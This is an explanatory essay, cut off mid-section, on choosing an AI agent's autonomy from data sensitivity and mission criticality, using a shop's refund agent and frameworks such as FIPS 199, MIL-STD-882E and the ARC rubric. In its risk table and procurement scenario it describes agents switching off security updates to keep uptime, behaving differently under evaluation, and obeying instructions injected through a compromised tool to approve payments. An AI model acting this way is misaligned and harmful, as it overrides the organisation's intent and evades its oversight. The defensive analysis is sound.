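# Choosing how much autonomy to give an AI agent, given the sensitivity of its data and the criticality of its mission

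## What an organisation decides when it sets an agent's autonomy

An AI agent is a system in which a language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to generate text) chooses and carries out steps towards a goal by using tools such as databases, email or code execution. An organisation that deploys one has to decide what the agent may do alone, what needs a person's approval, and what the agent must be unable to do. The choice usually depends on how much harm would follow if the data the agent reads leaked, and how much would follow if its work went wrong.

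A shop that wants an agent to handle refunds has several decisions to make about its autonomy. The agent reads a customer's complaint, looks up the order and delivery record, and can send money back to the customer's card. The shop must decide whether the agent can read only the disputed order or the customer's whole history, including address and payment details. It must also decide whether the agent can only draft replies or can pay refunds too, and if so, up to what sum and to which accounts. If some refunds need approval, the shop must decide which ones and who approves them. It must decide who checks the refunds that go out without approval, and how soon afterwards. Someone also needs to be able to stop the agent, which could mean cancelling one payment or shutting down the whole system.

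The shop can answer each of these differently. It might let the agent read everything but make no payments, or read one order at a time but pay up to £50 without approval. The agent's autonomy pattern is the combination of who decides each step, who can stop the agent, and what it can technically reach. A single word such as "autonomous" or "supervised" describes this combination badly.

### Agents, workflows and the space of possible actions

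Researchers do not agree on what an agent is. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace the disagreement back to the 1970s and find that the leading developers still define the term differently. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition depends on the model directing its own process and tool use. If independence is part of the definition, a refund agent that needs a clerk's approval for every payment barely qualifies, and it makes little sense to ask how much independence to give it. Anthropic's wording does not specify how much independence an agent must have, so it suits an organisation that has yet to choose.

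Agents also differ from fixed workflows, in which programmers set the steps in ordinary code and use a model only inside particular steps. If the shop built its refund process as a fixed workflow, code would fetch the order, a model would sort the complaint into "damaged", "missing" or "other", and code would compare the purchase date with the returns policy and either pay or refuse. The model might sort a complaint wrongly, but it could not look up the customer's other orders or write to the courier, because no step does so. An agent with access to the order database and to email could do both, in any order and as often as the model chose.

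An agent's action space is the set of actions it can take, and its tools and its permissions on those tools determine that set. Instructions do not shrink it. If the shop instructs the agent never to refund more than £200, a £300 refund remains in the action space until the payment system stops accepting refunds above £200 made with the agent's credentials.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as "the extent to which an AI agent is designed to operate without user ...". The paper distinguishes this from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends on the agent's tools. By these definitions, an agent that can only call a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day has low agency and high autonomy, while an agent with many tools that keeps stopping to ask for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.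 Action space, meaning the agent's tools and permissions, largely overlaps with agency but is easier to check, since an engineer can list them without deciding whether software has intentions.

The shop can change the refund agent's action space and its autonomy separately. If the agent can refund any sum to any card but a clerk must confirm every action, its action space is wide and its autonomy is low. A version that can only issue store vouchers of up to £10, but runs overnight with no one on shift, has a narrow action space and high autonomy. If the shop drops the clerk's confirmation from the version that pays cards, autonomy rises and the action space stays the same. If it withdraws the payment permission instead, the action space shrinks, and the clerk still confirms any remaining actions.

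Separate settings can still affect each other. Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body would state the highest level of autonomy allowed for an agent with a given model, set of tools and environment. A new tool could invalidate the certificate. They give the example of a tool that can manipulate a database, which creates more situations where the agent might need approval. Similarly, if the shop let its refund agent edit loyalty points, it could keep the rule that a clerk approves "consequential actions", but somebody would have to decide whether wiping out a customer's points counts as one.

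### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues grade autonomy by the role the user plays while the agent works. They define five levels and illustrate them with a research assistant that uses a computer and a browser to answer a question about the economics of generative AI. Here are the same levels applied to the refund agent, with a clerk as the user.

| Level and role | What the refund agent does | What control the clerk keeps |
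|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Summarises the complaint or drafts a reply when the clerk asks; may suggest a refund but does not send it unless the clerk accepts | Runs the whole case |
| 2. Collaborator | Shares a plan with the clerk and checks the delivery record while the clerk phones the customer | Edits the plan and the agent's work directly, and can take over at any time |
| 3. Consultant | Runs the case and asks the clerk for judgement along the way, for instance on how generous to be with a regular customer | Comments, asks for changes, pauses the agent; may have no way to take over |
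| 4. Approver | Settles the case and turns to the clerk only when it is stuck, lacks a password, or reaches an action that needs sign-off, such as a refund over £200 | Supplies what is missing, approves or rejects |
| 5. Observer | Decides and pays every refund itself | Reads the log and holds an emergency off-switch |

Levels 3 and 4 are easy to confuse, because in both the agent does most of the work and sometimes turns to a person. At level 3 the person is a consultant, who can shape the answer to a question such as "what would be fair to this customer?" The approver at level 4 accepts or rejects a finished proposal, such as sending £40 to the customer's card.

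Feng and colleagues think level 1 suits high-stakes work that needs expertise, and level 4 suits work made up of many lower-stakes decisions, where it saves people effort. They doubt that level 5 is worth its risks in most cases. They make exceptions for closed environments, such as simulations, where the agent's actions cannot affect the outside world, and for tasks so complex that a person's intervention would make the result worse. Neither exception covers a refund agent that pays money to real cards and handles claims a clerk can understand, such as one for a broken kettle.

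Their central claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. In the example, they keep the model, tools, environment and request fixed and describe the agent at all five levels. An organisation can require a very capable agent to consult its user before each action, or let a weak one run alone on a small, well-defined task. A good benchmark score alone is therefore no reason for the shop to give its agent more autonomy.

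The claim holds better for lowering an agent's autonomy than for raising it. A shop can always run a capable agent at a low level, but it gains nothing from running an agent at level 5 if the agent cannot finish a refund unaided. Feng and colleagues accept that capability influences autonomy, and the test they propose reflects this. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If the agent falls short of a chosen success threshold, the evaluator adds approvals and rejections, then consultation, then closer involvement, until it passes. The least involvement the agent needs to pass determines its level. This is the highest level at which the agent does the work adequately, and the shop still decides whether to run it at that level or a lower one.

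A lower level of autonomy also doesn't guarantee a lower risk. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money on its own with one that can do so only after a user gives simple approval, and conclude that the two carry similar risks in practice. By the same reasoning, the level 4 refund agent pays out the same money as the level 5 one if the clerk approves every refund it proposes.

An organisation has to adjust the definition of the user before using the scheme. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request. That works for a person with a research assistant, but in the shop the customer issues the request, and a shop would not let customers approve their own refunds. The definition also allows the user to be another AI system, so the arrangement would still count as level 4 if a second agent were the approver. A shop that wants a human approver has to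 say so, name the job that carries the role, and tell the person who holds it. Telling that person matters because, in research by Shome and colleagues cited by Lassiter and Bent, people working with agents were unsure of their own role, and some misunderstood when they had to take over.

### In, on and out of the loop

Practitioners more often describe these arrangements by where the person is relative to a loop of decision and action. With a human in the loop, the agent cannot take a given action until a person approves it. The point where the agent stops and waits is called an approval gate. With a human on the loop, the agent acts without waiting for approval, while a person monitors it and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, the agent acts and nobody can approve its actions or intervene.

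These terms describe individual actions better than they describe whole agents. The shop might keep a human in the loop for refunds above £200, on the loop for smaller ones, and out of the loop when the agent writes to confirm that a parcel has shipped. The terms also don't match the five levels exactly. The approver at level 4 is in the loop only for actions that need sign-off and when the agent gets stuck. The observer at level 5 has less power than a human on the loop usually does, because the off-switch can only stop all refunds at once. An ordinary arrangement, in which a supervisor watches refunds go out and can cancel individual ones, falls somewhere between levels 4 and 5.

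The three-part vocabulary became widely known through the debate on autonomous weapons. *Losing Humanity* (2012), which Human Rights Watch wrote with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic to argue for a ban on such weapons, sorted robotic weapons into those that fire only on a human command, those that fire under the oversight of an operator who can override them, and those that select targets and fire without human input. The US Air Force had already used similar terms in its *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009), which expected people to move increasingly from "in the loop" to "on the loop", monitoring the execution of certain decisions. The US Defense Department's 2012 directive made much the same distinction in other words. As Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out, the directive's "human-supervised autonomous weapon system" is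 a weapon with a human on the loop, but its broader term "autonomous weapon system" covers both supervised and unsupervised weapons.

Human Rights Watch counted a weapon as fully autonomous if a human was nominally on the loop but had so little chance to supervise that the weapon was effectively out of it. *Losing Humanity* describes a US system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. The operator has a veto, but according to the robotic warfare expert Peter Singer must use it within half a second, and few operators are willing to overrule the machine. Refunds are slower and far less grave, but lack of time can limit supervision there too. One supervisor responsible for several hundred payments an hour is nominally on the loop but has too little time to supervise most of them.

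Engineers who studied operators of automated systems had used the image of a loop earlier. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, a 1999 article in *Ergonomics*, described intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep operators involved and so reduce "out-of-the-loop performance problems", the trouble people have understanding and taking back a task a machine has been doing.

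### Levels of automation before language models

The idea of grading automation by levels is older still, and comes from work on undersea vehicles. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people remotely control these vehicles, especially their mechanical arms and sensors, at different degrees of automation. Its ten levels range from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human. The middle levels are the useful ones for agents. At level 5, which is an approval gate, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it goes ahead, and at level 7 it acts and then informs the human. None of the five roles described by Feng and colleagues corresponds specifically to level 6, but the shop could easily build it by holding each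 refund for ten minutes and paying unless a clerk objects.

*Modeling Human–System Interaction*, a later book, says that Sheridan and Verplank proposed the levels to counter a popular notion that systems were either automated or not. Critics complained that the scale gave designers no guidance on how to use it, and the book replies that the 1978 report was not meant to provide any. Feng and colleagues also call their sketches of the five levels descriptive rather than prescriptive. An organisation can use such a scale to see which levels exist, but it needs other reasons for choosing one.

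A single ladder also doesn't show which parts of a task are automated. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) rated automation separately for four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. One system can score high on some functions and low on others. The refund agent might by itself fetch every relevant record (gathering) and estimate whether the claim is genuine (analysis), but propose an amount that a clerk can change (decision) and have no power to pay (action).

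For an organisation concerned about both its data and its operations, this breakdown is more informative than an overall score. The shop's most cautious design, in which the agent only drafts and a clerk does everything else, appears very safe for payments. But the agent may already read every customer's address and purchase history, so information gathering is almost fully automated, and the clerk's payment checks do not limit what the agent has read. Conversely, an agent that sees only an order number and a price could pay small refunds alone and expose almost no personal data. Parasuraman and colleagues also warn that automation changes human work as well as replacing some of it. The clerk who used to investigate complaints now reviews the agent's conclusions.

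There are four competing views on how the sensitivity of the data and the criticality of the mission should affect an agent's design. The most cautious is to keep agents on low-risk work and leave the rest to people or fixed workflows. The second is to allow agents to do more serious work if a person approves every consequential action. The third is to rely on technical limits on what the agent can reach, to limit the damage from a bad decision. The fourth is to have people supervise agents as they act and widen the agents' autonomy as experience accumulates.

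## How data sensitivity and mission criticality are rated

An organisation needs to rate data sensitivity and mission criticality before it can apply any of these views. Data sensitivity is the harm that would follow if someone disclosed or misused the data the agent can read, and mission criticality is the harm that would follow if the function the agent serves stopped or went wrong. Organisations rated both long before AI agents existed, mostly for software whose behaviour programmers had fixed in advance, and newer rubrics for agents borrow heavily from those older methods.

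### The US federal ratings

US federal agencies rate their information systems using two standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 199, 2004) defines the ratings, and *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 200, 2006) combines them into one level for each system. Agencies must use both, except on national security systems, and NIST invites state governments and private operators of critical infrastructure to use them too.

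An agency starts by listing the types of information a system holds, such as medical records or contract documents. For each type it considers three kinds of security failure. A loss of confidentiality means that someone discloses the information without authority, a loss of integrity that someone improperly changes or destroys it, and a loss of availability that people cannot get at it when they need it. The agency then judges how bad each failure would be:

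- **Low:** a limited effect. The organisation still performs its main functions, though noticeably less well, or suffers a minor financial loss.
- **Moderate:** a serious effect. The main functions run much less effectively, or people suffer significant harm short of death or life-threatening injury.
- **High:** a severe or catastrophic effect. The organisation cannot perform one or more of its main functions, takes a major financial loss, or people may die.

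Most systems hold several types of information, so for each of the three failures, a system takes the highest rating among those types, which NIST calls the "high water mark". FIPS 200 then sets the system's overall impact level (low, moderate or high) to the highest of its three ratings, so a system is low-impact only if all three are low. The agency must start from the set of security controls for that level and can tailor it to its circumstances. NIST now also publishes a set of privacy controls that applies at every level.

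In one of NIST's examples, a power plant's control system distributes electricity to a large military installation. The system holds live sensor data and some routine administrative information.

| | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | Not applicable | High | High |
| Administrative information | Low | Low | Low |
| Whole system, by calculation | Low | High | High |
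| Whole system, after the managers' adjustment | Moderate | High | High |

The managers raised the confidentiality rating by hand because they thought the calculation understated the harm that would result if details of the system itself leaked. Under FIPS 200, the whole system is high-impact.

In another example, a law enforcement agency rates very sensitive investigative files high for confidentiality and moderate for integrity and availability. A system that held only those files would also be high-impact, so it would start from the same set of controls as the power plant's system. But an agent would be dangerous in the two systems for different reasons, which the overall "high" rating doesn't show. With the police files, the main danger is a leak, so the agency would want to restrict which files the agent opens and where it can send text. Requiring an officer to approve every edit would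 do little to prevent a leak. At the power plant, the main dangers are a wrong command and an interruption, so the plant would want to restrict what the agent can switch, and it would have to check that waiting for approval didn't delay something urgent.

NIST uses the highest of the three ratings because a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability eventually affects the other two in most cases. Someone who steals an administrator's password, for example, can use it to alter records or lock staff out. This is a good reason to secure the whole system to the highest standard any part of it needs, but a weaker reason to use the same rating to set an agent's autonomy, because an agent can make a serious mistake even when no one is attacking the system. Confidentiality corresponds roughly to data sensitivity, and integrity and availability to mission criticality. An organisation can see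 sensitivity and criticality separately only if it records all three ratings, not just the highest.

FIPS 199 rates information but not the programs that process it. NIST accepts that programs need protection and could have their own ratings, but assumes for simplicity that the information's ratings already cover the worst case. That assumption is reasonable for a program that prints delivery labels from a shop's address database. If the shop connects an agent to that database, the rating doesn't change, even though the agent could email the addresses to a stranger.

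The ratings measure consequence, not likelihood. NIST tells agencies to combine them with information about threats and weaknesses before they judge the risk.

### Tolerable downtime and loss

A business impact analysis rates an organisation's functions instead of its information. Continuity planners use it to decide what to restore first after a fire, a power cut or a cyberattack. They list the functions, ask the manager of each what would happen if it stopped, and record how the harm would grow over hours or days. The harm can be lost sales, penalties, injuries or a damaged reputation.

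Suppose the shop's refund desk stops working. Hardly anyone notices for a few hours, but customers start to complain after a day, some ask their banks to reverse the payments after three days, and the shop may miss a legal deadline after two weeks. The manager might set the maximum tolerable downtime, the longest stoppage the shop can accept, at three days. The planners would then set a shorter recovery time objective, the target for getting refunds running again, of say one day. They would also set a recovery point objective, the amount of recent data the shop can accept losing. For refunds it might be an hour's worth, because a shop that loses its payment records may pay people twice. The online checkout might tolerate only half an hour of downtime, so it rates as more critical than refunds.

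These figures affect how an agent should be designed. If a function can wait three days, it can wait overnight for a clerk to approve each payment, and the shop can switch the agent off at the first sign of trouble without losing much. If a function has to respond within seconds, as when a bank blocks a suspicious card payment, nobody has time to approve each action, and switching the agent off may do more harm than leaving it on.

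Downtime is a poor measure of failures in which an agent keeps working but gets things wrong. An agent that pays every claim twice has no downtime. For each function, the shop therefore also has to ask how fast losses would build up while the agent made mistakes, and how long it would take someone to notice. If the agent pays 200 refunds an hour at £30 each and 5% of them are wrong, the shop loses £300 an hour. With the same data, function and model, it would lose £18,000 over a 60-hour weekend with nobody watching, but only £300 if a supervisor noticed within an hour.

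### A safety standard that already counts autonomy

*MIL-STD-882E*, the US Defense Department's standard for system safety, normally rates a hazard by how severe an accident would be and how probable it is. For software, it replaces probability with the degree of control the software has, so the rating combines consequence with autonomy. The stated reason is that most software is specific to its application, so nobody can use past records to estimate how often a particular function will fail. An organisation deploying a new agent also lacks the records to estimate how often it will fail.

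Severity has four categories. A catastrophic accident could kill someone or cost $10 million or more, and a negligible one would cost less than $100,000 and cause no injury that keeps anyone off work. Control has five categories, from autonomous to no safety impact. Crossing the two gives a software criticality index from 1, the most demanding, to 5. These are the cells for the four control categories that affect safety and the three most serious categories of accident:

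| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: acts with no chance for anyone or anything to detect a fault and safely step in | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Semi-autonomous: acts, but leaves time for an independent safeguard to step in | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Redundant fault tolerant: issues a command that another controller must complete, with independent backups | 2 | 3 | 4 |
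| Influential: informs an operator's decision, but the operator need not act to prevent an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The index sets how rigorously the developers must check the software. At index 1, they analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth for safety. At 2 they can skip the code analysis, and at 3 they can also skip the design analysis. At 4 they only run safety tests. Index 5 covers all software with no safety impact, which needs no further checks. If the developers of index 1 software skip any of the required work, the programme manager must either pay for it to be done or have someone formally accept a high risk.

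The level of autonomy affects the index most where an accident would be critical, with the index going from 1 for autonomous to 4 for influential. Where an accident would be negligible, the index is 4 at every level of control that affects safety. Where it would be catastrophic, the index stays at 1 even if a safeguard has time to step in, and changes only when another controller has to complete the command.

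To count as "semi-autonomous", software must also leave enough time for an independent safeguard to detect a fault and act, so nominal supervision is not enough. By this test, a refund agent whose only supervisor is too overloaded to catch faults in time would count as autonomous.

The standard is still in force as amended, and the current edition is the US Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), known as Change 1. Arnold Engineering Development Complex, an Air Force test centre, based its own rules on that edition in *The Department of the Air Force Mishap Prevention Program* (2026). Its table has the same cells as the 2012 text, but the centre adds two rules that bear on agents. First, analysts must rate harm to people, equipment, the environment and working time separately, rather than combine them into one high water mark, because a measure that protects one may do nothing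 for another. Second, a design whose main safeguard is human action cannot claim an accident rate below the "occasional" band, which is a failure every 100 to 999 cycles, because the centre estimates the rate of human error in safety-critical work at between one in ten and one in a thousand.

The method needs adapting before an organisation can use it for agents. It was written for software that controls physical equipment, and its severity categories count a leak of personal data only by the money it costs. Some of the checks also work poorly for agents. Engineers can analyse the code that limits a refund to £200, but they cannot read a language model's code to find out when it will accept a claim as genuine. Organisations can still apply the principle that the same possible accident calls for more checking when the software has more control. The table in *MIL-STD-882E* looks like a risk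 matrix, but the standard states that it "is not an assessment of risk". The table sets out how much work developers must do before anyone can assess the risk.

### What agents add to a rating

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, Responsible AI Institute, July 2026) proposes a rubric made for agents. Data sensitivity is one of the rubric's twelve dimensions, and several others cover ways an agent can make the same data or function more dangerous.

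An agent can combine harmless records into a sensitive one. A delivery address, a note asking the courier to leave parcels with a neighbour until the 14th, and an order for an expensive television are each fairly ordinary, but together they show a burglar which house is empty and what is in it. The federal calculation cannot account for this, since the highest of three low ratings is still low. Somebody has to notice the combination and raise the rating by hand, as the power plant's managers did.

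The ways an agent can send data out matter as much as the data itself. An agent that reads medical notes and can only show a summary to the doctor who asked has one narrow way to leak them, while one that also has email and a web browser has many. Access to several systems increases the risk, because an agent that can use orders, payments and staff calendars can carry information or mistakes from one to another, and no single system's rating covers the whole path.

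Memory changes the rating over time. If an agent forgets everything when a case closes, an error affects one customer, but an agent that keeps notes for months can tell one customer something it learned from another, or keep applying a false conclusion long after the conversation that produced it.

The rubric also scores reversibility, meaning whether, how fast and at what cost someone can undo an action. A clerk can cancel a mistaken refund at no cost while the shop still holds the money, but once it reaches the customer's card, the shop has to ask for it back. The shop cannot recall an email that contains someone else's address. Because reversibility depends partly on the process, the shop can change this score by redesigning the process, without changing the agent's data or purpose.

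### The ARC rubric at work

An assessor using ARC scores each dimension from 1 (low) to 3 (high). Liu and colleagues illustrate the method with typical profiles of seven kinds of agent. Three of those profiles appear below, along with the criteria for scoring a 3 on each dimension.

| Dimension | What earns a 3 | Autonomous agent | Decision support | Transaction agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | No real-time oversight | 3 | 1 | 2 |
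| Decision scope | Decisions for the whole enterprise | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Temporal coupling | Continuous autonomous feedback loops | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Action authority | Full authority to execute transactions | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| System reach | Cross-domain or third-party systems | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Blast radius | Harm across the enterprise or to the public | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Persistence | Long-term memory | 3 | 1 | 2 |
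| Reversibility | Irreversible or cascading actions | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Control authority | Directs fleets of other agents | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Data sensitivity | Regulated or "crown-jewel" data | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Aggregation risk | Combines data across sessions or by inference | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Data egress paths | Several tools or external routes out | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | | 28 | 17 | 15 |
| **Average** | | 2.33 | 1.42 | 1.25 |
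| **Tier** | | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The framework uses the scores to assign an agent to one of three tiers. An agent is in tier 1 if every dimension scores 1. It is in tier 2 if its highest score is 2, or if the average is 1.5 or more. It is in tier 3 if any dimension scores 3, or if it operates at the highest of the five levels of autonomy described by Feng and colleagues, where the user only observes.

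The decision-support system, which gives advice but leaves the decision to a person, illustrates the rule. It scores 17 out of 36, and its average of 1.42 is below the 1.5 threshold. But Liu and colleagues rate its data sensitivity 3 because some systems of this kind work with regulated clinical or financial data, and that score alone puts the system in the top tier.

The average never changes an agent's tier in this framework. An agent that scores 1 on every dimension has an average of exactly 1, so it always meets the requirement that the average be below 1.5. If the average is 1.5 or more, at least one dimension must have scored 2 or more, which already rules out tier 1. Liu and colleagues say they keep the average because it separates low from medium risk, but under their own rules the highest score already does this.

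The lowest tier is also very hard to reach, and none of the seven profiles qualifies. An agent must score 1 on everything, which includes keeping no memory between uses, reading only non-sensitive data and needing a person for every action. Even a coding tool that only suggests lines for a programmer to accept lands in tier 2, because it keeps a memory of the session and may read confidential code. However, a table of ways to deploy coding assistants in the same paper puts that sort of tool in tier 1.

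At the top, the maximum rule has the opposite effect and puts very different agents in the same tier. The autonomous agent runs without real-time oversight, keeps long-term memory and works in continuous feedback loops, while the decision-support system changes nothing and leaves the decision to a person. Both are in tier 3, for which ARC recommends measures such as outside validation, continuous monitoring and reports to regulators, and possibly board approval. A separate checklist, covering things like personal data and financial transactions, can change which controls ARC recommends for each agent, but not its tier.

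The transaction agent's scores are harder to defend. Liu and colleagues describe such agents as executing purchases, payments and claims, and assume this one acts on its own while consulting people about preferences. Yet they give its action authority a 1, their rubric's score for agents that only read or advise. Full authority to execute transactions should score 3. That correction raises the total to 17 and the average to 1.42, the same as the decision-support system's, and moves the agent from tier 2 to tier 3. They may have had in mind an agent that can only place small orders within strict limits, but even that agent does more than advise.

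### The case for taking the maximum

Liu and colleagues expect the objection that their rule is too restrictive. Their example is software that listens to medical consultations and writes up the notes. Britain's National Health Service introduced it despite its high-risk features, and they credit it with large gains in efficiency. They still argue that no number of low-risk properties should offset a single high-risk one. A hospital agent that leaks patient records does the same harm even if it has a short memory and a narrow set of tools. They add that developers who learn early about a dangerous property can build safeguards around it, and that products built this way will last longer once governance rules become binding.

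The first part of this argument is sound as a rule for deciding who needs a close look. An average lets an organisation hide a serious problem among harmless features. A longer rubric makes this worse, because every extra dimension that scores 1 lowers the average. The paper offers no data for its prediction about innovation. Its worked examples also don't show that agents in higher tiers cause more harm, because the scores describe typical deployments rather than systems that anyone assessed.

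The maximum rule also has a drawback. Once an agent has a single 3, no other change to it affects its tier, whether the change makes it safer or more dangerous. A hospital could let its advisory system alter prescriptions without approval, or take away the system's email and memory, and the system would stay in tier 3 either way.

### Whether two raters would agree

All these methods depend on someone's judgement. Liu and colleagues name subjective scoring as a main limitation of ARC. They tried to make scoring less subjective by describing each score in detail, but accept that people will interpret the descriptions differently and reach different results. They do not report a trial in which several people scored the same agent, so the paper does not show how large the differences are.

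Two assessors who have read the rubric carefully could still put the shop's refund agent in different tiers. Suppose the agent can pay up to £50 without approval. One assessor might score its action authority at 3 because it executes transactions, while the other might decide that the £50 limit makes this less than "full" authority. Customer addresses could be confidential business records (2) or regulated personal data (3). A mistaken refund affects one customer, which suggests a blast radius of 1, but the agent deals with the public, which suggests 3.

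Taking the maximum catches a real danger better than averaging does, but it also makes such disagreements matter more. If an agent deserves a 2 on all twelve dimensions, and an assessor has a 5% chance of wrongly giving a 3 on each, independently of the others, the chance of at least one wrong 3 is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. The assessor would therefore put the agent in the wrong tier nearly half the time, whereas each wrong 3 would raise an average by only 0.08.

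An organisation can measure agreement before it relies on a rubric by having two people score the same agents independently and counting how often their scores match. The raw percentage overstates their agreement, because most scores in the ARC profiles are 1 or 2 and two people guessing would often match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the two match on 80% of scores and chance alone would give 60%, kappa is (0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6), or 0.5, which is halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The scores of 3 are the most useful to check, because they decide the tier. When the assessors disagree about one, their written reasons will usually show whether they read the rubric differently or knew different things about the agent.

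### From a tier to a design

An organisation can use a tier to decide who must review an agent, how much testing the agent needs and how senior the person who signs it off should be. The legal categories of high-risk AI similarly attach duties to a class of system. The shop can't use either to decide whether a clerk should approve refunds or whether the agent should see addresses.

Using the tier to choose the design is also circular, because the assessor scores autonomy, action authority and system reach, among other things, to set the tier. The shop therefore has to propose a design before it can get a tier, and if it changes the design, it has to score the agent again. Liu and colleagues recommend reassessing an agent whenever its abilities, tools or setting change.

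The shop can rate the customer data and the refund function before anyone proposes an agent. Those ratings depend on the shop's business and stay fixed while it compares designs. It can then score each candidate on the dimensions it can change, such as reach, memory, outbound channels and reversibility, and keep the individual scores next to the tier. The drafting agent that reads every customer's history might reach tier 3 because of its data, while the paying agent that sees almost none might reach it because of its authority to pay. Both deserve a thorough review, but reviewers should ask why the drafting agent needs the whole history and what prevents the paying agent from paying the wrong person.

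## The case for keeping agents on low-risk work

The most cautious of the four views is that organisations should use agents only where a leak or a mistake would do little harm. Six national cyber security agencies, two from the US and one each from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, took this position in May 2026 in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The guidance tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security kept the restriction when it updated the Canadian edition, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), in September.

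To count as low-risk, a task has to rate low on both data sensitivity and criticality. An agent that answers shoppers' questions about opening hours would qualify. The refund agent probably wouldn't, since it reads addresses and pays out money, but that depends on the threshold. The agencies tell organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and let them choose their own threshold for "low-risk". If the shop chose the lowest tier of the ARC rubric, it could use almost no agents, whereas NIST's "low" rating might allow an agent that pays refunds of up to £10 without seeing addresses.

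The agencies also want organisations to consider simpler remedies before they build an agent, including reducing or dropping low-value processes. Suppose the shop's clerks spend half their time investigating claims for less than £5. The shop could pay those claims without investigation, which would leave much less work for an agent. In a shorter version of the guidance, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) similarly asks organisations to consider whether a particular use needs AI at all, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. The centre adds that an agent is not ready for deployment if the organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain the agent's actions.

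### Five kinds of risk

The agencies sort the dangers into five classes and give examples of each.

| Class of risk | How it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than its job needs, or someone steals its credentials | A calendar assistant can read everyone's meetings, including those of people who never asked it for anything |
| Design and configuration | Developers connect components they haven't vetted, or check permissions only at start-up | A support agent keeps relying on an old authorisation after an attacker takes over its scheduling tool |
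| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, or obeys a malicious instruction | An agent told to maximise uptime turns off security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structural | Errors spread between connected agents and tools | One agent invents a result and the next accepts it as true |
| Accountability | Nobody can work out what caused an action | Several agents together approve a wrong payment, and their separate logs don't show where the error began |

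Ordinary software has some of these problems too, and the agencies advise treating agent security as part of general cyber security. Their case for a special restriction depends more on how hard it is to check that an agent is safe. Small changes in wording can change the results of existing tests, and the tests only partly reproduce real conditions. Agents may also behave differently during evaluation. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners conclude that gaps in the tests can make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably.

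An organisation that cannot estimate how often an agent will fail can still limit the harm a failure would cause. When the likelihood of failure is hard to estimate, the US military's safety standard requires more checks. The agencies doubt that the available checks are good enough for agents, so they restrict agents to low-risk work instead.

### How a minor tool can expose a critical function

In one of the agencies' scenarios, an imaginary organisation uses an agent to approve purchases and write to suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output. Then an attacker takes over a low-risk tool that the procurement agent uses.

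The agencies don't specify the tool, but suppose it looks up exchange rates. It holds no sensitive data, and if it stopped working, staff could find the rates elsewhere, so both its ratings would be low. But the agent reads whatever the tool returns, and an attacker who controls the tool can return instructions along with the rate. If the agent follows them, the attacker can change contracts and approve payments, which the tool had no permission to do. Security engineers call such an agent a "confused deputy", a trusted program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The payments go out under the agent's own identity, so the logs look normal and the organisation takes longer to notice.

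An organisation therefore has to judge an agent's risk by what the agent could do if any one of its components were compromised, rather than by rating each component separately. The scenario is less convincing as a reason to keep agents out of procurement altogether. The attacker could have done much less with an agent that could draft purchase orders but not approve payments, so supporters of technical limits could cite the same scenario in support of their own view.

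### What the agencies would allow, and when

Most of the guidance is practical advice on building and running agents. Designers should give each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and build in control points so that an agent approved for low-risk work can't move on to riskier work by itself. Organisations should first deploy the agent with narrow access and set it to stop and ask a person when a situation is uncertain. Once the agent is running, they should monitor its tool calls and decisions as well as its final output. A person should approve any action where a mistake would do serious damage, such as deleting critical records, and the designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions those are.

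For high-stakes actions, the agencies recommend agreement among several agents plus a person's approval. This seems to conflict with their main rule, because an agent confined to low-risk work should never take such an action. One explanation is that a task rated low-risk can contain a dangerous step. For example, an agent that tidies old files may be able to delete the only copy of a contract. The agencies also know that organisations already use agents for more serious work, and may want to make that use safer.

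The agencies don't state when the low-risk rule would stop applying. They do say that until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, organisations should expect agents to behave unexpectedly and put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency. They also recommend expanding an agent's access and autonomy in phases, using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or roll back. An organisation could treat that as a route out of low-risk work, but the agencies don't say what test result or period of safe operation would be enough. A published standard evidently isn't enough, because the NCSC's shorter version already refers readers to one, ETSI EN 304 223.

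### Choosing a fixed workflow first

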